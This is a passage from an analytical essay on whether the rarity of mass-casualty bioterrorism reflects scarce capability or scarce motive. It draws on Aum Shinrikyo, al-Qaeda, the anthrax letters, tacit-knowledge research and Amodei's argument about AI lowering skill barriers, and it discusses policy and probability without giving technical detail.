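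Pursuing a biological weapon is also a poor measure of wanting to kill thousands. About 17 percent of the biological incidents in POICN involved what *Going Viral* calls idiosyncratic motives, such as a personal grudge or a delusion. People with such motives were most likely to attack particular individuals. Too few people are known to have clearly wanted mass casualties for a regression to predict that wish.

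### Those who did want mass death

Jenkins came to think that his remark no longer described many terrorists. In *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), he pointed out that the worst attacks of the 1970s killed tens of people, those of the 1980s killed hundreds, and those of 11 September 2001 killed thousands. Long and brutal conflicts had worn down earlier restraints, squeamish members had dropped out, and groups needed higher death tolls to make headlines. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had also replaced political programmes. Many terrorists now wanted both a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. To Jenkins, jihadists seemed ready to kill millions if necessary, though even they argued about whether it was acceptable to kill Muslims in the process.

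Jenkins still argued that the threat was overblown in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, a later pair of essays in which he and Lauder took opposite sides. It is consistent to believe that some groups would gladly use a nuclear weapon but are very unlikely to get one.

Al-Qaeda is the clearest example of a group that has wanted to kill on this scale. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, called acquiring unconventional weapons a religious duty, and Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric who became one of its leading propagandists, justified using chemical and biological agents. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that the group has kept this ambition since both men died. In 2022 it published a book in which one of its leaders, by then dead, wrote that jihadists "must strive to possess" such weapons. In June 2025 a senior figure in its Yemeni branch said that preparations were under way for an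 attack on the United States that would surpass September 11.

Statements like these are weak evidence, because threats are easy to make and they frighten people. Some also describe a motive other than killing as many people as possible. Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that the group needed to possess such weapons to deter its enemies, and that using them would depend on what those enemies did. Many governments have said similar things about their own arsenals. But al-Qaeda also worked on unconventional weapons in secret before 2001. This is better evidence of motive than public statements, since a group that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to hide the work. Together with the attacks of September 11, it leaves little doubt that al-Qaeda's leaders were willing to kill thousands of people with such a weapon.

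Other groups have wanted even more deaths. RISE, a small group of radical environmentalists in 1970s Chicago, planned to kill most of humanity with biological weapons and repopulate the Earth with people who shared its ideals, according to *Going Viral*. Groups with apocalyptic aims are rare, according to the article, and those with real capabilities are rarer still, but decades from now such a group might look back on COVID-19 as proof of what a disease can do.

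The motive has therefore been rare but not absent. If very few groups seriously intended to kill thousands, the record is also weaker evidence of how hard the task is. Suppose only three groups ever made a serious attempt, each with a one in five chance of success. All three would fail about half the time. It is good news that so few groups have had the motive, but if a few more were determined to try, one might succeed.

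### How much does a very rare motive matter?

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation within about a century at one in 30. He thinks few people want to cause such a catastrophe. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he described thinking of some terrible act and realising that almost nothing would stop a person from doing it. If nobody does it, he said, we learn something about how rarely people want to, although some may have been caught early.

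Ord added that this lesson may apply only to the small number of people who have had the means so far. He thought that if a hundred times as many people gained the ability, we could infer very little from the track record about what would happen next.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would try to kill everyone if they could. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about one in 10,000. If ten million people have it, the chance is 63 percent. The first group could behave perfectly for decades without giving anyone much reason to trust the second. (The calculation assumes that people with the ability are as likely as anyone else to have the motive, which may well be wrong.)

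Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-law estimates, doubts this argument too. He mainly objects that Ord asks what will happen once such people can cause a global pandemic but never shows that they will be able to. Thorstad also disputes the evidence of motive. Ord's best example is Aum Shinrikyo, which he says sought to destroy humanity. Thorstad says research on the cult clearly shows this is false. He also cites synthetic biology experts who list among the field's "myths" the idea that terrorists want biological weapons in order to cause mass casualties.

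Thorstad is right that Ord's argument is incomplete. It explains why a rare motive could become important, but not how rare the motive is or how many people will have the means to act on it. An estimate as high as one in 30 needs support on both points. If Aum Shinrikyo did not want to destroy humanity, Ord's main example also doesn't support his argument.

The objection is much weaker against the risk of an attack that kills thousands. Whatever Aum Shinrikyo's leaders believed about the end of the world, their attacks show that they were willing to kill large numbers of strangers. The "myth" is false only as a claim about terrorists in general. Most have shown no interest in biological weapons, but al-Qaeda's leaders did. Evidence about the typical terrorist cannot settle an argument about rare motives.

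### People who would not make a small attack

Ord assumes that we can learn something from the record about how often people with the means want to cause a catastrophe. Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that we may learn almost nothing from it about people who sincerely believe that the world would be better without humans. They might believe this because they care deeply about animals or want all suffering to end.

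People who want humanity gone for the sake of a better world would have little reason to carry out a small attack. A terrorist who wants attention or political concessions can get some of either by killing ten people, but these people would gain nothing from ten deaths and may consider them a pointless cruelty. They would therefore not attack until they thought they had a decent chance of killing everyone. If nobody has yet had that chance, the record of attacks would look the same whether there were ten such people in the world or ten thousand.

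This problem differs from the anthropic shadow because plenty of observers would exist, but they would have no attempts to observe. It also makes the absence of failed attempts at extinction less reassuring, since that absence is no evidence about people who have not tried because they think causing extinction is impossible.

Kaufman's reasoning seems sound for the people he describes, but it is much less clear that many of them exist. He says the belief is uncommon but "not that rare", and gives no estimate. He also notes that even most radical environmentalists would regard human extinction as a disaster. His argument also requires people who can hold this conviction for years without telling anyone who would report them or acting on it in a smaller way.

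At least one person with similar beliefs did not wait to attack. On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner 2025) describes him as a "promortalist", someone who thinks it is better for living beings to die sooner than later. Promortalism is an extreme offshoot of *antinatalism*, the view that it is wrong to have children because life contains so much suffering. In writings he apparently left behind, the bomber said he wanted to rid the planet of all life. His attack could not have brought that goal noticeably closer, so by Kaufman's reasoning he should not have made it.

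The bombing suggests that such beliefs sometimes motivate small attacks, but one case can't show how often. It suggests that about ten people have been willing to kill for this belief if one in ten of them would make a small attack, or about 1,000 if only one in 1,000 would. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and even if somebody did, a single case would be a poor basis for an estimate. The people who act early may also differ from the ones Kaufman fears most, who would be more patient and careful.

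Baumgartner links the bombing to a wider set of attacks that American investigators call "nihilistic violent extremism". Some of the online groups in this category hope that society will collapse or that everyone will be killed, and two recent school shootings had connections to this scene. But members of these groups often admire earlier mass killers and want to be admired in turn, so they have an obvious reason to carry out small attacks. The groups are evidence that some people now describe total destruction as their goal, but we can learn little from them about people who would work towards it in secret.

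Counting the people who believe humanity should die out is no better a way to estimate how many would kill on this scale than counting attackers. The best-known antinatalist philosopher, David Benatar, argues that it is better never to have been born, but he strongly rejects any association with people who would use violence. Many of those who read or repeat such ideas online presumably mean no harm either. A survey could find out how many people think human extinction would be good, but perhaps very few of them would be prepared to cause it, and those few would have good reason to lie.

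## Have those who wanted to lacked the means?

The few organisations that clearly wanted to kill on a large scale have had poor results with unconventional weapons. This is the best evidence that capability has been scarce. Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all had far more money and people than an ordinary terrorist cell, so if they failed because the work is hard, most other groups would probably fail too.

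### Three groups with money and people

Aum Shinrikyo's founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing could be a virtue. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, he chose doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities as his closest aides, and at its peak the cult had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere. Bergen writes that it had hundreds of millions of dollars from donations. The Mackenzie Institute, a Canadian think tank, cites a Japanese police estimate of more than $1 billion in assets. Both figures may be right, since the cult also owned businesses.

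Aum Shinrikyo spent about five years on chemical and biological weapons, but its attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo killed fewer than 25 people in total, and its biological attempts apparently harmed nobody. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a web page from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, reports that more than 5,800 people injured in Tokyo later received compensation. ABC News puts the number of people the group murdered by any method at 27. By comparison, a single gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in 2016.

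Al-Qaeda began working on unconventional weapons in the 1990s. Harmouch reports that bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, oversaw the nuclear and biological work and that a university-trained chemist ran the early chemical programme. A Pakistani microbiologist and an American-trained Malaysian army captain set up a laboratory, and the group also had contacts with retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on the subject, called the effort methodical and professional. The American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 ended the effort before it produced any publicly known attack.

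A presidential commission later found that al-Qaeda had got much further with one biological weapon than American intelligence agencies had realised, according to OODA Loop's *al-Qaida Makes Surprising Weapon Advances*. The agencies do seem to have been right that the group probably had no nuclear device.

The Islamic State had more of almost every resource. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and could tax and extort the people it ruled, who outnumbered the population of New York City. About 40,000 jihadists came from around the world to join it. It used chemical weapons at least 52 times on the battlefields of Syria and Iraq, according to a count reported by the Los Angeles Times (2017). Bergen describes these weapons as crude, and even the group's more ambitious effort between 2015 and 2017 fell short of what armies used in the First World War. START's database records fewer than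 1,000 known deaths for all non-state attackers combined, so the Islamic State's total there must also be below 1,000.

Bergen concludes from this history that terrorists could not use true weapons of mass destruction "because the barriers to entry were so high". He also cites men in Britain, Germany and India who tried to make a toxin between 2003 and 2025 and never used it. Those cases are weaker evidence because the authorities caught the men, so nobody knows what they would have managed otherwise.

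A lack of general education can't have been the main barrier. In 2006 Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets, including the September 11 attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. Bergen mentions this because educated recruits may adopt new technology quickly. But it also means that jihadist groups have had technically trained members for decades without turning them into successful weapon makers.

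### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 look like the reverse case, in which the attacker had the skill but perhaps no wish to kill thousands. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In February 2010 the Justice Department announced that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

If they were right, one of the country's leading researchers in the field, with access to secure government laboratories, killed about a tenth as many people as the Orlando gunman. Bergen makes this comparison to show why terrorists tend to prefer guns. It is weaker evidence of what an expert could do, because the sender addressed the letters to particular journalists and members of Congress, and may have wanted to frighten a few prominent people rather than kill as many people as possible.

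Two official reviews later questioned the scientific part of the FBI's case. Alice Gast, who chaired a National Research Council committee that reviewed the scientific evidence, told reporters in 2011 that it was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (National Academies, 2011) states the committee's main finding in its title. The FBI replied that its case had always rested on the whole investigation, not on the science alone.

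Three years later the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FBI had lacked a common framework for its genetic tests, so four contractors had each developed them differently. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) described this finding as support for the earlier committee's doubts. The GAO took no position on whether Ivins was guilty, and neither review pointed to another suspect. But Ivins had denied involvement, the case against him was circumstantial, and no jury heard it.

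The committee could reach no significant conclusion about how skilled the sender was, although the Justice Department had written that the sender "must have possessed significant technical skill". The letters are therefore evidence that such an attack requires an expert only if they were sent by Ivins, whose career shows he was one. If someone else sent them, we don't know how skilled that person was.

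### Why money and degrees may not be enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, argue that biological weapons are harder to make than published science suggests mainly because the work depends on *tacit knowledge*. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan 2016), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, compares it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual.

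*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it could be written down, but nobody has done so, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. Some is manual and visual skill that a person develops over years of practice, like a baker's feel for dough. The rest belongs to a team whose members have different specialities and have learned to solve problems together, so no member could reproduce the team's work alone. Outsiders have trouble acquiring all three, since researchers normally learn them by working in established laboratories.

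A virologist's published paper may therefore leave out most of what made the work possible. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholars' reviews of the same book, gives the example of a controversial influenza study. The researchers needed ten years to prepare it and four to carry it out, then described it in eight pages.

The article *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argued that states that had gathered the necessary information and experts still could not count on success. The book that followed, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), compares the large American and Soviet programmes and the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. It concludes that developing bioweapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what sponsors expect, however much they spend.

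The Soviet Union is the most striking example, because it seemed to have every advantage. Its government could order scientists to work on weapons, spend freely and keep everything secret. But, as Nolan recounts, the secrecy badly damaged the work. Many scientists could not discuss their work even with colleagues in the same laboratory, and KGB officers reported on their progress. Some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or their programme, and others followed orders they knew would lead to failure. Results improved when officials let scientists talk more freely.

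The American programme was too secretive in its early years but later let its scientists mix with academics and other outsiders, which helped them learn. But Eden and colleagues describe its management as badly coordinated, often reorganised and a low priority for the government. Both descriptions can be true, since the book treats the exchange of knowledge among scientists as one condition of success, and political support, money and the ability to coordinate many specialists as others.

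Vogel focuses more on the people who assess threats. She argues that they see the problem through a "technological frame", which leads them to count materials and equipment and pay too little attention to who would use them. An analyst who knows that a group has bought a laboratory can easily assume that the group can do whatever the laboratory was built for. American assessments of Iraq before the 2003 invasion are the usual example of wrongly inferring a weapon from the means to make one.

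On this account, terrorists face a dilemma because they have to hide from the police, but hiding cuts them off from the colleagues and teachers through whom people acquire tacit knowledge. According to Philip Egert, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, Aum Shinrikyo lost such knowledge when security worries made it move its operations from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area. Unlike a state, a small group usually can't build a closed community large enough for its scientists to learn from one another, which is a good reason to expect most such groups to do worse than the Soviet Union did.

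This is only partly reassuring. The Soviet programme was wasteful but still built up enormous stocks of biological agents, so poor organisation delayed a superpower without stopping it. Armies also want weapons that they can store and rely on in a war, whereas a terrorist might be content with much less. And the barrier applies mainly to outsiders. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the barrier did not stop him, because his job had given him the skill.

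Egert goes too far on this last point. He rejects the claim by Daniel Gerstein, a former US homeland security official, that the world is "literally one rogue microbiologist away" from a devastating attack, noting that no research or weapons programme has ever made such a thing possible. Gerstein offered no evidence that it is possible. But the dispute is over what the lack of a past example means, and probably very few trained microbiologists have wanted to kill thousands of people.

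### How much can three failures show?

If every well-supplied group has the same chance of success, three failures in three attempts are consistent with a chance as high as 63 percent, at which all three would fail one time in twenty. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next group a one-in-five chance of success. Neither number justifies much confidence that the next such group will fail.

Even a count of three may be too high. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018), in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, found that the Islamic State seemed to place little value on chemical weapons as a way to achieve its larger aims. Its propaganda advertised many other atrocities but appeared not to mention its chemical attacks or boast of its skill. The researchers could not confirm this lack of enthusiasm without secret intelligence or far more of the group's own documents, and they thought the episode predicted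 little about its future chemical terrorism. If they are right, the group's poor results are partly evidence of weak motive. Its leaders certainly wanted to kill many people, but they had guns, bombs and an army to do it with.

Al-Qaeda is a doubtful case for a different reason. Harmouch, like Allison, attributes the absence of attacks to outside pressure, and denies that the group lacked technical ability. The article quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who thought the absence of attacks after September 11 was due "more than anything else" to the American government, particularly its intelligence agencies.

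Both have some stake in this view, since Morell helped to run one of those agencies and Harmouch heads a security consultancy. The commission's finding that the biological work was more advanced than expected does support them. But the programme had not produced a usable weapon when soldiers arrived, even if it was getting closer. Lack of skill and outside pressure are hard to separate here, because the invasion cut short the time available to acquire the skill.

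Without those two groups, only Aum Shinrikyo is left, and a single failure rules out almost nothing. Counting each of the cult's attacks as a separate trial would not help much, because the same people carried them out under the same leader. The attacks are good evidence of Aum Shinrikyo's abilities but weak evidence of anyone else's.

Aum Shinrikyo was also a very odd organisation. Followers paid to drink Asahara's bathwater and wore electrical headgear that they thought would synchronise their brain waves with his. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, success depends on colleagues who trust each other and can admit that something isn't working, which seems difficult in a cult built on obedience to a prophet. A more sober group might have done better with the same money, but it might also have been less inclined to want an apocalypse. If the beliefs that make people want mass death also tend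 to make them bad at organising research, fewer groups will have both the motive and the capability than if the two were unrelated. This is speculation, and al-Qaeda is an obvious counterexample, since it organised the September 11 attacks with great discipline.

The case that capability was scarce therefore rests mostly on the explanation for the failures rather than their number. Evidence from state programmes and ordinary laboratories, as well as from terrorists, shows that acquiring tacit knowledge and working as a team are difficult for everyone, so we would expect the groups to have had poor results. This makes the case a good deal stronger than three failures alone would, at least for the period in which they happened.

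### Failures from an earlier period of biology

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists worked in the early 1990s, and al-Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan ended in 2001. Since then, researchers in *synthetic biology* have tried to make altering living things more like engineering, with standard parts and predictable results. In 2009 two political scientists, Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, described the field as a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", and hence on one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

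Jefferson and colleagues replied that this mistook the field's ambition for its achievements. They pointed to iGEM, an annual competition in which teams of students build biological systems from standard parts. Students usually needed a lot of help from senior scientists. One who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn even the basics. A researcher who followed two teams reported that they failed repeatedly, partly because many of the standard parts were unreliable. Participants at a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in London noted that engineers build aircraft from well-understood parts, but that this doesn't enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

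The comparison is a good argument against the idea that anybody will soon be able to do anything, but a weaker one against the worry about groups with money and some trained members, who are much closer to engineers than to the general public. Standard parts may not remove the need for skill, but they can reduce the number of skilled people a project needs, which would help small groups most. The observations of student teams are also getting old, since they date from around 2009 to 2011.

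Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 roundtable, raised this problem about the book. Scientists had published a much easier method of editing genes in 2012, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book, and Eden asked whether its claims would still hold and how anyone would know. She suggested finding out which skills the new tools still require and which they make unnecessary. That is a better test than another count of terrorist failures, because researchers can do it without waiting for someone to attempt an attack. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still held that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve.

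### Is Aum Shinrikyo a reassurance or a warning?

Aum Shinrikyo had impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation, but failed to create a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) thought this failure suggested that making such weapons might be far more difficult for terrorists than the many people who called it easy had supposed.

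Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, was harsher about the alarm that followed. Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, summarise his complaint that officials had come to use "bioterrorism" for any use of a biological weapon, by a state or anyone else, and had then attributed to terrorists capabilities that only states had. Government exercises made this worse. One in 2001 assumed that a disease would spread from person to person at about three times its historical rate, and one in 2005 assumed that terrorists had achieved something neither the American nor the Soviet programme had managed. Leitenberg also noted that no state was known to have helped a terrorist group obtain biological weapons.

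Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and colleagues made the best-known case for the opposite reading in a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, some of them in a Tokyo prison. CNAS (2011) publicised the study with a comparison to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded. According to Fox News, Danzig said at the launch that groups like Aum Shinrikyo can look "almost laughable" while they fail. He and his colleagues found that persistence had been the key to the cult's success with nerve gas, and they expected other terrorists to find their own "paths to WMD".

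Danzig and Rosenau disagree less than this suggests. Rosenau wrote about the biological programme, which failed. Danzig and his colleagues drew their warning largely from the chemical programme, which killed people, and they too concluded that biological weapons are probably much harder for terrorists to make. As a rule of thumb, they thought makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The estimate for biologists fits poorly with the cult's own history, because its biologists had years and still failed.

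The roulette comparison also assumes that enough persistence would eventually produce an attack that killed 1,000 people, which the record does not establish. The revolver has a loaded chamber by definition, so a player who keeps pulling the trigger will eventually die. Aum Shinrikyo's persistence produced attacks that killed at most 14 people each, and the cult's history gives no basis for estimating how likely further attempts would have been to kill 1,000.

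Danzig's argument about time is stronger. A group that learns from its mistakes becomes more dangerous the longer it survives, so a failure in its second year is poor evidence of what it could do in its tenth. Aum Shinrikyo had its five years largely because the police had not connected it to earlier crimes, including the 1989 murder of a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son. Police raided its headquarters two days after the Tokyo attack.

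## What happens to the inference when the means become easier to get?

Defence analysts often say that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the saying to J. David Singer, who defined perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent in a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament. If either falls to zero, so does the threat. Fifty years without a mass-casualty attack are evidence about the product of the two but very little evidence about either one alone, which becomes a problem as soon as one of them changes.

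### Two worlds with the same history

Imagine a world in which 10,000 amateurs want to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year. In another world, only ten people want to, but they are experts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

In both worlds, the average is 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century, and the chance of 50 years without an attack is 61 percent. A historian who knew only the number of attacks could not tell the two worlds apart, however long the record was. But their futures can differ greatly, depending on whom a new technology helps.

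| | Amateurs' world | Experts' world |
|---|---|---|
| People who want an attack | 10,000 | 10 |
| Yearly chance of success for each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of 50 quiet years | 61% | 61% |
| Expected attacks a year if everyone's chance doubles | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year if everyone has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance | 10 | 0.01 |
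| Expected attacks a year if only the experts improve, to 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

If a technology doubles everyone's chance of success, forecasters can double the old rate without knowing which world they are in. If it brings amateurs up to the level of experts, the amateurs' world goes from one attack a century to ten a year, and the experts' world stays the same. A technology that helps only people who already have the skill raises the rate in the experts' world and leaves the amateurs' world unchanged.

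Even a small probability that we live in the amateurs' world can greatly raise the expected number of attacks once the means become easier to get. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 1 percent, and a technology then gives everyone at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The forecaster should now expect about 0.11 attacks a year, 11 times as many as before. Fifty years without an attack could not have lowered the 1 percent, because they were equally likely in both worlds.

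After 50 years without an attack, the rule of three limits the number of people able to attack, multiplied by each person's yearly chance of doing so, to about 0.06 attacks a year. That limit is consistent with 60 experts who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, 60,000 amateurs who each have a one-in-a-million chance, or 60 million people who each have a one-in-a-billion chance. The record alone therefore puts no upper limit on the number of attacks after the means become easier to get.

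How much a tool raises a small chance of success also depends on why the chance is small. Someone who has to get through six independent steps, with a one-in-ten chance at each, has a one-in-a-million chance overall. If a tool makes three of the steps certain, the chance rises to one in a thousand. But if five steps were already easy and only the sixth was hard, a tool that helped only with those five would not change the overall chance.

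*Who Should We Fear More*, an article in the journal *Health Security*, builds a general model of this kind, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. When an attack takes many steps, the perpetrator is probably a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. The model is simple and its results follow from its assumptions, but it shows why "the means are getting easier" is too vague to support a forecast.

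### What could tell the two worlds apart?

People who study the subject disagree about whether mass-casualty attacks have been rare because few people can carry them out or because few people want to. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limitations, and that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. His answer was that most people don't want to do it.

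The disagreement matters in practice because keeping the means out of general reach is worth almost any effort in the amateurs' world but achieves little in the experts' world. There, the police would do better to look for the ten.

Failed attempts are the most obvious evidence. If everyone who wanted an attack tried about once a decade, there would be 1,000 attempts a year in the amateurs' world and one a year in the experts' world. START's database records only about eight a year, including the smallest. Even if the true number is several times higher, it looks much more like the experts' world.

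However, this comparison assumes that people will try no matter how poor their chances are. Someone who thinks an attack would take years of work and almost certainly fail will probably not start, or will choose a bomb instead. The difficulty that makes attempts fail also makes them rare, so the number of past attempts is a poor guide to how many people want to carry out such an attack.

This also makes motive harder to define. If motive is a wish strong enough to act on, whether someone has it depends on the effort required. A man who would spend a weekend on mass murder, but not five years, would gain a motive if the time required fell from five years to a weekend, even though his wishes hadn't changed. The number of people with the motive therefore depends on how difficult an attack is, and the historical record covers only high levels of difficulty.

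Perceived difficulty matters as well as real difficulty. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme. It also reports that Japan took the 1925 Geneva Protocol as a sign that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful. Public warnings that the means are becoming easier to get could therefore lead more people to try, whether or not the warnings are correct.

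A better test of motive is what people do with weapons that are already easy to get. Guns, vehicles and fire are within reach of most adults in many countries, so the number of people who use them to kill strangers is some evidence of how many would like to. That number is tiny relative to the population, which supports Manheim, but it is not tiny in absolute terms. Clauset and Woodard's data include 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks over 40 years. If one in a thousand of those attacks had been carried out by people who wanted to kill thousands and had found an unconventional weapon as easy to use as a bomb, there would have been about 13 mass-casualty attempts in that time.

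Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is even roughly right. Transformer asks whether a typical American mass shooter, a man in his thirties with no special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he could. Many shooters want to confront their victims or be seen doing it, and a disease would allow neither. Counts of conventional attackers also leave out the people Kaufman worries about, who would see no point in a small attack.

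Computer crime shows what can happen when software replaces skill. Transformer quotes Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, who contrasts the huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks with fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she says, it is hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what prevents people from using biological weapons or whether it is "something different". Many people attack computers now that it is easy, but usually to steal money or secrets, and killing thousands of strangers isn't profitable.

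### How rarely do skilled people attack?

People who already have the relevant skills are a third source of evidence, because difficulty has deterred them less. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with scientists from more than 30 Swiss academic institutes. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and another had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse. Most thought the danger very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. Participants pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years and that research had led to only one large case of misuse, the anthrax letters.

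At 10,000 doctorates a year, American universities have produced about 250,000 biologists with doctorates since 2001. Together, they have accumulated roughly three million person-years since qualifying, and none is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack. The rule of three then gives a rough upper limit of one attack per million person-years.

That limit would still allow ten attacks a year among ten million people with the same ability and inclinations. It is also too low if most of these biologists could not have carried out an attack, which seems likely, since few of them work on anything relevant. If only one in a hundred had the skill, the limit rises to one attack per 10,000 person-years, or 1,000 attacks a year among ten million skilled people. The true rates are probably far lower than these upper limits, but the limits support Ord's warning about judging a large group by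 a small one.

The calculation also assumes that people who acquire the ability through new technology would be as peaceful as trained biologists. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects them to be less peaceful.

### Joy, Amodei and the link between ability and motive

This worry is older than modern AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that the weapons of the 20th century had required rare materials, protected information or large-scale facilities. But he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

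Joy was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs over 17 years and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy wrote that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei quotes Joy at length and suggests that the ability to kill on this scale may be negatively correlated with the motive to do so. Anyone able to cause a plague today is probably highly educated, disciplined and resourceful, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. Powerful AI would break this correlation by giving "the disturbed loner" the capability of a trained virologist.

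Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people have the skill to carry out a mass-casualty attack and 1,000 have the motive. If skill and motive are unrelated, about one person has both. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, the expected number falls to about 0.1. Once a tool gives everyone the skill, all 1,000 people with the motive have both, whatever the correlation was before.

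The increase is therefore a factor of about 1,000 without the negative correlation and about 10,000 with it. Most of it comes from the larger number of people with the ability, so Amodei's argument holds even if he is wrong about the correlation. The correlation mainly affects how much we can learn from skilled people. In this example, someone who estimated motive from the behaviour of the skilled would get a figure ten times too low for everybody else. The correlation also means that multiplying average motive by average capability gives the wrong answer, because the risk depends on how often the two occur in the same person. Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that a formula of this kind, which American agencies have used to decide what to protect from terrorists, can lead them to spend money in the wrong places.

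Amodei's claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated is plausible, but he gives no data for it and acknowledges exceptions, including Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins. The evidence on organised terrorists points the other way, since many of the jihadists Bergen and Pandey studied had been to university. The claim fits lone attackers better, and Amodei is mostly concerned with them.

He also says that none of these attackers used a contagious agent because they lacked the ability. They probably did lack it, but he assumes they would have wanted to use one. Neither Kaczynski nor the sender of the anthrax letters is known to have tried to kill thousands of people. Kaczynski sent bombs to people he had chosen, and the sender of the anthrax letters also picked particular targets.

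### The objection Amodei takes most seriously

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could use AI to carry out such an attack may still not do it. Many lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of work even with an AI model's help, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

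He replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used AI models to help with other kinds of violence. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Advances in biology may also make attacks more selective, which would remove one reason to hold back. He writes that even a rare motive only has to arise once. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as the means became widely available, but that the risk would be serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

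The reply is persuasive as a reason for precautions but less persuasive as a forecast, because it shows that the protection could fail without showing how likely that is. Amodei worries that there are "potentially a large number" of people who would use an easy way to kill millions, but he doesn't estimate how many, and the whole dispute depends on that number.

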